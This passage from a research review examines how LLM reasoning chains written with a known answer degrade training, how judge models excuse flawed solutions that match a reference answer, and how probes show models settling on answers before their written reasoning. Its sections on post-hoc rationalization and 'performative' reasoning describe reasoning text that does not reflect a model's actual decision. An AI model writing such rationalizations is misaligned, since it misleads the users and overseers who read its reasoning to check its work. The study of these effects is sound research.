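Lee and colleagues also kept the gold answer in the prompt and varied only the instruction. With "derive first", they asked the model to work the problem out from scratch and reveal the answer at the end. They call the two neutral instructions "final check" and "out-of-band".

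| Instruction | MATH-500 score after training | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive first | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Final check (neutral) | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Out-of-band (neutral) | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Including the answer in the prompt lowered the score by about one point, and asking the model to reason towards that answer lowered it by about fifteen more. The derive-first instruction also reduced the answer-first rate to 36.0%.

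The instruction test doesn't establish whether a neutral prompt would produce good chains for questions the model has failed, which are the only ones for which STaR gives hints. Qwen3-8B had already solved all 935 test problems without the answer, so under a neutral instruction it could solve them again and leave the supplied answer unused. On a question it has failed, a model may have no way to reach the answer except by working towards it.

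The closest evidence comes from an imitation of STaR in the same study. The researchers combined correct question-only chains with hinted chains for the problems Qwen3-8B had failed. The hinted chains made up 45.8% of the data, and adding them lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2% to 91.2%. If the loss were proportional to the share of hinted chains, it would have been about 7.4 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that it was smaller because the problems the model had failed also taught it something new.

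In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) studied explanations written with a teacher's answer key. They tested only what the text revealed and did not train a model on it. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, explained 1,000 GSM8K problems in three conditions: with no key, with a private note containing the correct answer, and with a note containing a wrong answer, one higher than the correct one. The prompt, much like the derive-first instruction, told the model to write as if it were deriving the answer.

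The researchers cut each explanation short and had the model answer from the fragment. With the correct key still in the prompt, the first tenth of an explanation led to the right answer 99.7% of the time. But the model did just as well with the key and no explanation, so it was reading the key. Without the key, the same fragments led to the right answer 12.6% of the time, compared with 11.3% for fragments of explanations written without a key, so the explanations written with the key did not reveal the answer noticeably earlier.

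The key still influenced the final answers. The explanations reached the correct answer 78.2% of the time without a key, 89.1% with the correct key and 61.3% with the wrong one. Of the 387 wrong answers given with the wrong key, 272 repeated the number in the key. A low answer-first rate therefore doesn't rule out that a supplied answer steered the explanations. Shen and colleagues tested one small model on easy problems. Stronger models might be harder to steer, or their explanations might show the influence less.

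Telling a model to hide the answer does not always make its reasoning better training data. In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), Peng, Chen and colleagues showed a large Qwen3 model 100,000 chat requests with a finished response to each, and had it write the reasoning. They trained smaller models on the results and tested them on AIME 2025.

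| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Ordinary answer-given reasoning | 33.3 | 56.7 |
| Told not to reveal the answer until the end | 35.0 | 52.5 |
| Told more forcefully | 33.3 | 49.2 |
| Reasoning written from an outline | 40.0 | 56.7 |

The instruction to hide the answer barely helped the smaller model and made the larger one worse. Peng and colleagues suggest this may be because the instruction made the reasoning depend more on the supplied response, even though the two shared slightly fewer words. They measured dependence by how much the response reduced the writing model's uncertainty about each next word of the reasoning.

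The outline in the last row lists the steps without their results, such as "calculate the ratio" rather than the ratio itself. The model writes the outline first and then follows it. When the researchers also trained the model that wrote the outlines and reasoning, Qwen3-8B's score rose to 44.2%, still far below the original 70.0%.

These losses are harder to interpret than those in the 935-problem experiment. The chat requests contained little competition mathematics, so training on any reasoning for them might have lowered AIME scores, and the AIME comparison includes no model trained on reasoning written from the question alone. The supplied answers were also whole responses, which give a model much more to copy than a single number does.

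Peng and colleagues compared the two kinds of reasoning on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat. Models trained on 16,000 examples scored 45.2 when the reasoning was written from the question alone and 44.0 when it was written in the ordinary way with the answer given. The outline method scored 48.2. Giving the answer therefore did almost no harm on this test, where many different responses are acceptable.

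### Other models, code and multiple-choice questions

Lee and colleagues repeated the main experiment with seven more models, each trained on its own chains. The second column of the table shows how many points the answer-first rate rose when the model could see the answer. The other columns show MATH-500 scores.

| Model | Rise in answer-first rate | Before training | After question-only chains | After answer-given chains |
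|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.6 | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2 | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 17.9 | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 11.1 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 11.0 | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 9.3 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −0.2 | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

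The models whose answer-first rate rose most also lost most from training on answer-given chains, with a correlation of 0.96. For four of the models, the researchers predicted the loss before measuring it and were off by 0.2 to 5.4 points. A team could therefore screen a model with little compute by sampling some chains before training. Eight models is a small sample, though, and six of the results come from single training runs. The researchers left out a ninth model, Phi-4-reasoning, which had the largest rise, because both of its trained copies scored below 5%.

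Training on answer-given chains can still improve a model. It raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's score from 79.6% to 82.4%, although training on question-only chains raised it to 89.7%. This helps reconcile the study with STaR, where GPT-J started with very low scores. Hinted rationales could improve GPT-J even if they were worse than rationales it might have written without hints, whereas a model that already scores 95% has more room to get worse.

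Training on answer-given chains also lowers scores when a different model wrote the chains. Qwen3-8B scored 79.2% after training on Llama-Nemotron-8B's answer-given chains and 94.0% after training on its question-only chains. With chains from GLM-Z1-9B, the scores were 82.8% and 93.0%. The results were less stable when the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was trained on Qwen3-8B's chains. It lost an average of 6.9 points over three runs, with losses of 16.8 and 4.0 points and a gain of 0.2.

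For programming tasks, the supplied answer was a complete reference solution, and a chain counted as correct if its code passed the tests. After training on 379 tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 68.3% of the problems in MBPP+, a programming benchmark, when the training used question-only chains and 58.8% when it used answer-given chains. On HumanEval+, another programming benchmark, it solved 72.8% and 63.6%, respectively. Of the answer-given chains, 92.1% repeated part of the reference solution word for word, compared with 12.2% of the question-only chains.

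Lee and colleagues found no loss on two multiple-choice tests. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, the two copies of Qwen3-8B scored 54.8% and 54.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, which has difficult science questions, the copy trained on answer-given chains scored 40.2% and the other 37.6%, a difference within the noise. The researchers argue that on such tests a model has to select an option and do little derivation.

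That explanation is doubtful for GPQA-Diamond. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 41.9% on it in this study but 58.1% in Peng and colleagues' tests, which suggests that the model did less reasoning in this study. If so, damage to its reasoning would barely affect its score here. In Peng and colleagues' tests, its score fell to 49.5% after training on answer-given reasoning, though these tests again included no question-only copy for comparison.

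Lee and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters and used one main training recipe, a single pass through fewer than a thousand examples. Much larger models might write better reasoning chains when given the answer, and mixing those chains with other training data might reduce the harm.

### Why correct chains can teach badly

Lee and colleagues attribute the harm to the difference between the two distributions. A model that has only the question draws its reasoning from P(r|q), so it has to search for the answer by trying an approach, checking it and perhaps abandoning it. If the model also has the answer, it draws from P(r|q,a) and can skip the search. Another model trained on this reasoning learns to write as if it already knew the answer.

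This account has a difficulty, because the question-only chains in the experiment also follow P(r|q,a). The researchers kept only the chains that reached the gold answer, and by Bayes' rule this selection produces rationales in the proportions that the formula gives. In the basketball example, 94% of the question-only attempts that end in "Sacramento Kings" would name Buddy Hield, the same share as for the ideal reasoner who knows the answer.

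The harm therefore came from what the model wrote when its prompt contained the answer and a request to justify it, not from conditioning on the answer in the mathematical sense. Reasoning written from such a prompt can differ from what mathematical conditioning would produce. A question-only chain that passes the filter was still written by a model searching for a result it did not know. The instruction test is consistent with this explanation, since rewording the request removed most of the harm even though the answer stayed in the prompt.

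In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), Kim, Luo and colleagues measured how much less a model searches for an answer when it can see the solution. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 problems that it solved at most half the time. Without a solution, it wrote about 13,000 tokens (fragments of text) per problem and used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times. When it could see a full solution, including all the reasoning behind it, it wrote about 1,900 tokens and used those words about 9 times.

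Kim and colleagues then trained the model on 800 correct chains, written either with or without the solution in view. It scored 90.9% on MATH-500 and 51.0% on AIME 2024 after training on chains written without the solution, compared with 65.5% and 20.2% after training on chains written with it. They attribute the lower scores to the missing expressions of uncertainty, which often mark the points where a model reconsiders its approach. But the chains written with the solution in view were also about six times shorter, and this comparison did not control for length.

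Their better evidence comes from a separate training run that supplied no solutions and only penalized using those words. Accuracy fell in that run too, but by less than when the training used solutions.

Training on reasoning that leaves out the search for an answer does little harm when a model will face only familiar problems. Kim and colleagues point to a chemistry dataset with six main types of question, in which the test questions resembled the training questions. Training guided by known solutions improved accuracy on it and shortened the reasoning. Their mathematics tests, however, included unfamiliar kinds of problem, where a model needs to notice when its first idea has failed.

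### Reaching an answer and teaching how to reach it

Models can usually write reasoning that reaches a given answer, but training on that text does not necessarily teach a model to reason. Even Qwen2.5-3B reached the answer it was given 89% of the time, and hints let GPT-J produce rationales for questions it had failed. In the 935-problem experiment, every chain in both sets reaches the correct answer, yet training on one set rather than the other still made a 16-point difference.

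When Kim and colleagues gave a model the solutions to 100 problems without the thinking behind them, its accuracy rose from 30% to 78%. But it still searched for the answer, writing almost as much and expressing almost as much uncertainty as it did alone. When they included the thinking, accuracy rose to 98% and the search largely vanished. Judged only by how often they reached the answer, the chains written with the thinking included would have looked like the best ones to train on.

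A known answer can also guide training without the model imitating text written with the answer in view. *One Student, Many Teachers* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which a "student" model writes its own attempt from the question alone. A copy of the model, the "teacher", sees the gold answer, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. This raised the mathematics score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base only from 16.4% to 20.6%, while a teacher that saw worked demonstrations raised it to 67.0%.

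Ma and colleagues argue that a teacher given only a short final answer has no steps to follow and invents a justification. Their measurements also suggest a simpler reason, that the teacher had little to add. On science and tool-use tasks, at least 85% of the words that such a teacher ranked among its ten most likely were already among the student's ten most likely.

Lin and colleagues had more success with RAVR, which trains a model directly on answer-given reasoning but restricts that reasoning. RAVR uses the same kind of prompt as their experiment with 50 hard questions. It rewards a rationale only if the rationale makes the gold answer more probable than the model's question-only reasoning does on average. It also penalizes differences between the two kinds of reasoning, which discourages the model from writing rationales it could never have produced without the answer.

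After this training, Qwen3-1.7B's score on GPQA-Diamond rose from 21.5% to 40.9%. DAPO, a strong reinforcement-learning method that uses the gold answer only to grade the model's attempts, reached 35.4%. The comparison is between whole training methods, so the gain may not come only from the reasoning written with the answer in view. The model also started from a low score, as GPT-J did.

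## Judging reasoning when the answer is known

If knowing an answer helped a model understand the reasons for it, the model should also get better at finding flaws in those reasons. The hardest test is a solution that reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning, because comparing answers doesn't expose the fault. Jiang and colleagues found with MATCHA that models write such solutions themselves, so a model that checks reasoning will encounter them in practice.

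### Correct answers with planted flaws

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, built a dataset of such solutions called Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning (VAIR). They took math problems with sound solutions, from GSM8K and other grade-school and competition sets, and spoiled the reasoning without changing the answer. Each of the 1,001 resulting solutions has one of four flaws:

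- **Missing premise:** the problem no longer states a fact that the solution uses, so nobody could solve it as written.
- **Shuffled steps:** the steps appear in random order.
- **Missing step:** the solution skips a necessary inference.
- **Circular reasoning:** Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrote the solution as confident assertions that assume the answer.

Nine models graded the solutions from 0 to 3, using a rubric with six worked examples. In one example, a shuffled solution gets a 1, so the models had been told that order matters. Any grade below 3 counted as catching the flaw. The models also solved the original problems, graded sound solutions, and graded solutions with wrong reasoning and a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues gave the same four tasks to 195 American adults, using only grade-school problems. The table shows the percentage each group got right.

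| | Solving the problem | Accepting a sound solution | Rejecting a wrong answer with wrong reasoning | Rejecting a correct answer with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 94.7 or more | 90.5–96.6 | 97.4–99.9 | 25.2–83.4 |
| People | 80.8 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |

In the results Sun and colleagues first published in May 2026, GPT-5.4 had the lowest score on VAIR, at 48%. Their updated paper covers more models and reports 52% for GPT-5 and 25% for the older o1. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 83%. People were only 6 points worse at grading VAIR solutions than at solving problems.

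The human gap is small partly because people often failed to solve the problems. They also marked down 17% of the sound solutions, so they may have rejected some flawed ones out of general strictness rather than because they found the flaw. The average of the scores for accepting sound solutions and rejecting flawed ones is about 79% for people, 71% to 74% for GPT-5, and at least 87% for Claude Fable 5, even though the models' set included harder problems. The best model therefore judges reasoning better than these people did, but much less reliably than it solves problems.

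The type of flaw also matters. Most models caught circular reasoning, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly on missing steps, where people were also close to chance. In one problem with a missing step, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The solution calculates that 40 miles remained after the first stop, then concludes that he rode 25 miles between stops without showing the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission but gave full marks on the grounds that the student had done the subtraction "internally". Many teachers might do the same, so at least some of VAIR's gap depends on how strictly one reads the rubric.

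### Do the models check the answer instead of the steps?

Sun and colleagues argue that the models are prone to "answer confirmation bias", in which a model solves the problem, sees that its answer matches the solution's, and then overlooks or excuses the flaws. The high scores on wrong answers fit this account. These scores did not depend on a recognizable writing style, because five models still caught 89% to almost 100% of wrong solutions that imitated the style of the originals.

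The researchers had Claude Haiku 5.5 classify the models' written reasoning, or summaries of it where companies don't release the full text. Models often solved the problem themselves before grading. When a flawed solution had the correct answer, they frequently missed the flaw or invented an excuse for it, but they rarely made excuses when the answer was wrong. People who classified 100 examples agreed with Claude only about three quarters of the time, so the measured frequencies are rough.

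One circular solution is to a problem about Jeff, who has 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. It justifies the answer of 20 trucks by citing a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium". GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, crediting the student with an equation the student had not written. The solution includes a valid check that 20 and its double add up to 60, but it never derives the 20.

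Sun and colleagues also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to tell from the internal states of four models with public weights whether a solution was sound. In GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on sound solutions that the model had accepted and flawed ones that it had rejected. The probe did worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model had accepted.

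This evidence is weaker than it looks because, in the training examples, the model had accepted every sound solution and rejected every flawed one. The probe could have learned to predict the model's verdict rather than whether the reasoning was sound, and it would then fail wherever the verdict was wrong. However, even a probe trained on all three groups did little better than chance on the flawed solutions that GPT-oss-20B had accepted.

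Among shuffled solutions, a probe trained on all the groups identified 84% as flawed, while GPT-oss-20B marked down only 23%. The model's internal states evidently contained information about the scrambled order that did not affect the grade. The model may have graded the disorder leniently because the answer was right, or it may not have treated disorder as a serious fault. GPT-5.4 wrote that the order of one shuffled solution was "not ideal" but involved no real logical flaw.

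To test whether the answer influenced the verdict, the researchers took flawed solutions that the models had accepted and increased each whole-number answer by one. They then copied the internal states produced by the wrong answer into the model as it read the original solution. The verdict changed to "incorrect" in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

This confirms that the answer affects the verdict, as it should, since a wrong answer is a good reason to reject a solution. The result doesn't show that the models would have found the planted flaw if the correct answer had not distracted them. In one case, GPT-oss-20B rejected a circular algebra solution only because a coefficient was 22 instead of 21. Qwen3-4B still accepted about half of the solutions after the change, so it wasn't checking the answer reliably either.

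Training a model to score individual steps doesn't remove the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one such model, caught 94% of solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of VAIR solutions. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training labels may be partly responsible. Developers often label a step as good if a model that continues from it tends to reach the correct answer. A strong model can repair a gap or a jumbled order as it continues, so a bad step may get a good label.

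### Physics solutions judged with and without the answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compares judging with and without a supplied answer, which VAIR doesn't do, and it uses mistakes that models made naturally instead of artificial flaws like VAIR's. The study used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, giving 237 solutions. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer but at least one false step.

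Physicists looked for the first false step in 174 of the 237 solutions, and two models that debated each other looked for it in all of them. The lead researcher then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. A step counted as an error only if it asserted something false, so leaving out a derivation, which VAIR treats as a flaw, did not count.

Eight models judged whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where the first one was. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written a third of the solutions. Each model judged the solutions once with only the problem and the solution, and once with a reference answer that the prompt described as known to be correct. The prompt also included a warning that a solution can reach the correct answer through a false step.

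Giving the judges the reference answer raised their average score from 64% to 80%. The score is the average of the share of faulty solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed, so guessing would score 50%. But a program that only compared each solution's final answer with the reference would score 89%, even though it would miss all 24 faulty solutions with correct final answers. The average score is therefore a poor measure of how well the judges checked the reasoning.

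Yeadon and colleagues also gave seven of the judges false reference answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how each change affected the share of solutions the judges flagged.

| Solutions | Change in the reference answer | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | From none to the correct answer | +29.9 |
| Correct answer, false step | From none to the correct answer | −8.3 |
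| Wrong answer | From none to the solution's own wrong answer | −38.9 |
| Sound | From the correct answer to a wrong one | +58.0 |

The correct reference helped judges flag solutions with wrong answers but did not help them find errors in the reasoning behind correct answers. Their performance on the second task fell by 8.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 19.6 points to a gain of 3.0, so the drop doesn't show that the reference made them worse.

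The 24 solutions are also a limited test of whether judges can spot a bad argument. In eight, the model made the error while exploring an idea or later repaired it. Seven had errors in side remarks, and seven had calculation errors that did not affect the result. The main argument failed in only two. Part of one question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency rises or falls when a mute is attached to the bridge. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency falls because the mute adds mass.

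The reference did help the judges locate errors. They named the exact first false step in 38% of the 107 faulty solutions, compared with 26% without it. Part of that rise came from flagging more solutions, but a gain remained after correcting for lucky guesses. So knowing the answer can help a model find where the reasoning went wrong, probably when the error changed the result. The judges also placed the error too late more often, in 35% of faulty solutions compared with 21%, as one would expect if they worked backwards from a wrong conclusion.

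### When the reference answer is false

The judges' verdicts depended heavily on whether the solution's answer matched the reference. In 177 cases, a judge had identified the exact first false step without a reference. When given a false reference that matched the solution's wrong answer, the judges passed the solution as free of errors in 98 of those cases (55%), compared with two when given the correct reference.

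Wrong references also misled stronger judges. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no reference, but 19% when the reference matched the wrong answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share fell from 84% to 27%.

Some of this change is reasonable, because only 16% of solutions with correct answers contained an error, compared with 45% of all solutions. A judge that relies on the reference should therefore expect fewer errors in solutions that agree with it. But the final answer doesn't change whether a step is false, so a judge that has found a false step shouldn't need the reference to confirm it.

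The judges also flagged errors that did not exist. When the reference contradicted a sound solution, 83% of the new flags blamed a step within the reasoning rather than the conclusion. This resembles rationalization in the other direction, since the judge has been told that the solution is wrong and produces a reason.

Reference answers can also be wrong by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer wrong or physically defective in 16. They used corrected answers in their own tests, but a judge given the originals could approve bad reasoning or reject good reasoning.

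### Models that recognize reasoning better than they produce it

An older experiment suggests the opposite. In *Direct Evaluation of Chain-of-Thought in Multi-hop Reasoning with Knowledge Graphs*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2024) found that models recognized valid reasoning far better than they produced it. A knowledge graph is a database of facts that each link two entities by a relation. If the question is which language is spoken in the country that contains Corfu, a valid reasoning path goes from Corfu to Greece to the Greek language.

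In the recognition test, models received a question, its answer and a path, and classified the path as valid or invalid. In the production test, they received only the question and generated both the steps and the answer. A program then checked whether those steps matched a connected path in the graph. The table gives results for three now-outdated models on ComplexWebQuestions, where nearly all the questions tested need two steps. The last two columns are F1 scores out of 100.

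| | Paths judged correctly (%) | Valid paths accepted (%) | Own reasoning | Own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 89.9 | 70.3 | 37.1 | 49.9 |
| Vicuna 33B | 92.8 | 83.5 | 15.9 | 44.5 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 78.0 | 18.8 | 34.0 | 49.8 |

On GrailQA, a harder set, ChatGPT's own reasoning scored only 4.2, while its answers scored 23.7.

The recognition scores are inflated because three quarters of the paths were invalid, so a model that rejected everything would score 75%. LLaMA 2 nearly did this, accepting fewer than one in five valid paths. Giving valid and invalid paths equal weight lowers its score from 78% to 58%. ChatGPT's score falls from 90% to 83% and Vicuna's from 93% to 90%, so both still clearly recognized valid paths.

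They may have done so without following the reasoning, because they could spot many of the invalid paths from the supplied answer alone. Nguyen and colleagues made invalid paths by replacing entities at random, shuffling the steps or borrowing a path from another question. A borrowed path usually ends somewhere other than the supplied answer, and so does a shuffled two-step path. For example, reversing the Corfu steps makes the path end at Greece instead of the Greek language.

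A model could therefore reject nearly all the shuffled and borrowed paths by checking whether they end in the correct answer. That check would catch no flawed solutions in VAIR, where they all end in the correct answer. This difference could explain why ChatGPT rejected 93% of shuffled paths in 2024, while many far stronger models accepted shuffled math solutions in 2026.

The production tests differ just as much. VAIR's problems were easy for the models, and Sun and colleagues scored production only by the final answer. Nguyen and colleagues chose harder questions and required every step to be right. Each study's design favoured the result it found. The models in the knowledge-graph study also had the answer only when judging, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of having the answer from the ease of recognizing a path. Asking the models to write a path towards the supplied answer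 would have helped to separate the two.

### How explanations affect people's trust

People often read a model's explanation to decide whether to believe its answer. If the model writes a convincing explanation for any answer it receives, those readers may miss mistakes.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with science and math problems from India's engineering entrance exam. The participants were five groups of 25 high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problems. Each person saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for judging them correctly. For one group, a different model, DeepSeek-V3, received each answer and wrote an argument that it was correct.

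| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0 | 51.0 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the one-sided argument raised people's acceptance of correct answers by almost 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by about 4, so their overall accuracy rose from 54% to 58%. Palod and colleagues conclude that explanations written for a given answer persuade people whether or not it is correct. Their data support that conclusion only weakly for wrong answers, because each group judged only about 100 of them and a difference of 4 points could easily be chance. Even so, people with the one-sided argument accepted more than half of the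 wrong answers, so it did little to help them reject errors.

Presenting arguments for and against an answer worked better. It reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7 points compared with no explanation and still raised acceptance of correct ones. Arguing against the answer forces the model to look for faults that it need not mention when only defending it.

Other studies disagree about whether explanations help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 crowd workers checked factual claims and relied too much on a model's explanation when the explanation was wrong. The model judged the claims itself, so the problem isn't limited to explanations of a supplied answer.

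*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that model-written explanations helped people answer questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw the explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the model's answer. They also correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the model got wrong, more than any other group. LSAT questions usually contain everything needed to assess an argument, so readers may have been able to check the explanation against the question. Palod and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately chose problems that their participants could not check.

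The participants were also asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the arguments DeepSeek-V3 wrote afterwards, but for only 56.5% of the reasoning DeepSeek-R1 wrote before answering.

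## Whether models settle on an answer before they reason

Experiments with the question-only condition assume that the model's reasoning produces its answer. But a model could settle on "Sacramento Kings" as soon as it has processed the question, then write about the tournament and Buddy Hield. It would then be explaining its own answer in the question-only condition and the gold answer in the other. Any difference between the two sets of rationales might only reflect how often its own answer was wrong.

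### Interrupting the reasoning

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, had models write a full chain of thought, then cut it off after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. They also forced an answer before any reasoning. Comparing these answers shows when the answer last changed. They tested GPT-OSS-20B and models from the Qwen3 family, all trained to reason at length before answering.

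Qwen3-4B changed its answer on only 32% of questions, not counting brief changes that it soon reversed. When it changed its answer, it wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. These averages combine very different tasks, as the table shows for Qwen3-4B. Unlike the 32% figure, the table includes brief changes, and its last column covers only chains in which the answer changed.

| Task | Answer never changed (%) | Share of reasoning after the last change (%) |
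|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool from a list | 97.7 | 41.3 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6 | 35.7 |
| Writing a search query | 53.5 | 64.7 |
| Questions with a numerical answer | 19.4 | 42.6 |

The tool questions made up 1,000 of the 3,500 chains, so they lower the 32% average considerably. Qwen3-4B generally decided early when choosing tools, but not when doing mathematics. On numerical questions, it changed its answer about 80% of the time, and removing all the reasoning lowered its accuracy by about 60 points, compared with 15 on the multiple-choice questions.

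An answer that never changes can also be a guess. On Humanity's Last Exam, 39% of the answers never changed, but only 5% of all answers were correct, so more than 85% of the unchanged answers were wrong.

### Whether a forced answer is a settled one

A model forced to answer partway through its reasoning will produce something, even if it hasn't settled on an answer. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by forcing answers at the same point with two different wordings. If the model has settled on an answer, right or wrong, the wording shouldn't matter much. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of the reasoning and 16% of the time in the final third. Stopping the reasoning as soon as successive forced answers agreed gave the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the models finished reasoning.

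Models can also lose an answer they had early on. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes arithmetic problems that models could often answer correctly straight from the prompt, but less often once they had begun to reason. If a model counts as committed only once every later forced answer is correct, the models committed near the end of their reasoning.

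*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied models choosing actions. The preferred action last changed about halfway through the reasoning, after six changes on average. The probability of the action the model eventually took rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the final quarter. Settling early undermines the comparison between answering and explaining only if it happens before the reasoning starts, and these models wrote a good deal before they settled.

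### Looking for the answer inside the model

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to predict a model's eventual answer from unfinished reasoning. They forced the model to answer before it had finished reasoning, trained a probe on its internal states, and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judge whether the text so far had indicated an answer. They call reasoning "performative" if the probe or the forced answer reveals the eventual answer well before the text does. A performative chain reads as if the model were still undecided, unlike the answer-first chains that do harm as training data.

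DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, a larger relative of GPT-OSS-20B, showed the same pattern on MMLU, where most questions call for recall. The probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the text reader became accurate later. On the much harder GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference in rate of improvement between the probe and the text reader was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.435 and 0.227.

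One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer more than 90% probability before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On another question, about the output of a line of Python 3, the probe initially predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed at the same time. So even on an easy test, some of the reasoning helped determine the answer. In the 215 of 522 MMLU chains where the probe stayed above 90% throughout, reconsideration, backtracking and sudden realizations were less than half as frequent per step as in the rest.

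Models without special training in long reasoning show a similar split. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes to predict five small models' final answers to two-choice questions from the models' internal states just before they began to reason. A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and judging social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on whether statements about sports were plausible, and only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction. It raised the accuracy of one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, from 65% to 90% on that task, but by less than one percentage point on anachronisms.

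Being able to predict a model's answer doesn't prove that the model has already chosen it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) separates the answer a model would give if stopped now from the answer it will eventually give. A probe trained on final answers estimates the eventual answer, and it might do so just by detecting something in the question, such as a telephone in a medieval battle, that will steer the reasoning later.

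To test for a causal link, Cox and colleagues added the direction their probes had found to the models' internal states. This changed answers more often than adding random directions of the same size. In one case, the altered model justified its new answer by writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But they made the change at every position from the start of the reasoning to the final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly rather than an earlier decision. The same method rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning-trained model they tried.

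*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied how reasoning models decide whether to call a tool. A probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning, and changing the model's internal states reversed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test. The reasoning then often justified the new decision. This fits well with Datta and colleagues' results on tool questions, where the forced answer almost never changed.

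### Computing the answer while writing

The clearest opposing result comes from arithmetic. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples showed the models how to write out the steps: B = 2 + 3, B = 5, A = 1 + B, A = 1 + 5, A = 6. Every value was a single digit, and the models solved nearly all the problems.

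The researchers trained a separate linear probe for each variable at each text position and model layer. They used 10,000 problems for training and 2,000 for testing. No arithmetic expression appeared in both sets, so the probes could not rely on memorized sums. The table shows how often the best probe read the right value on two-step problems like this one, with the range across the nine models.

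| Value | Before the chain (%) | During the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B, the sub-answer | 29–67 | 95–100 |
| A, the final answer | 18–26 | 93–100 |

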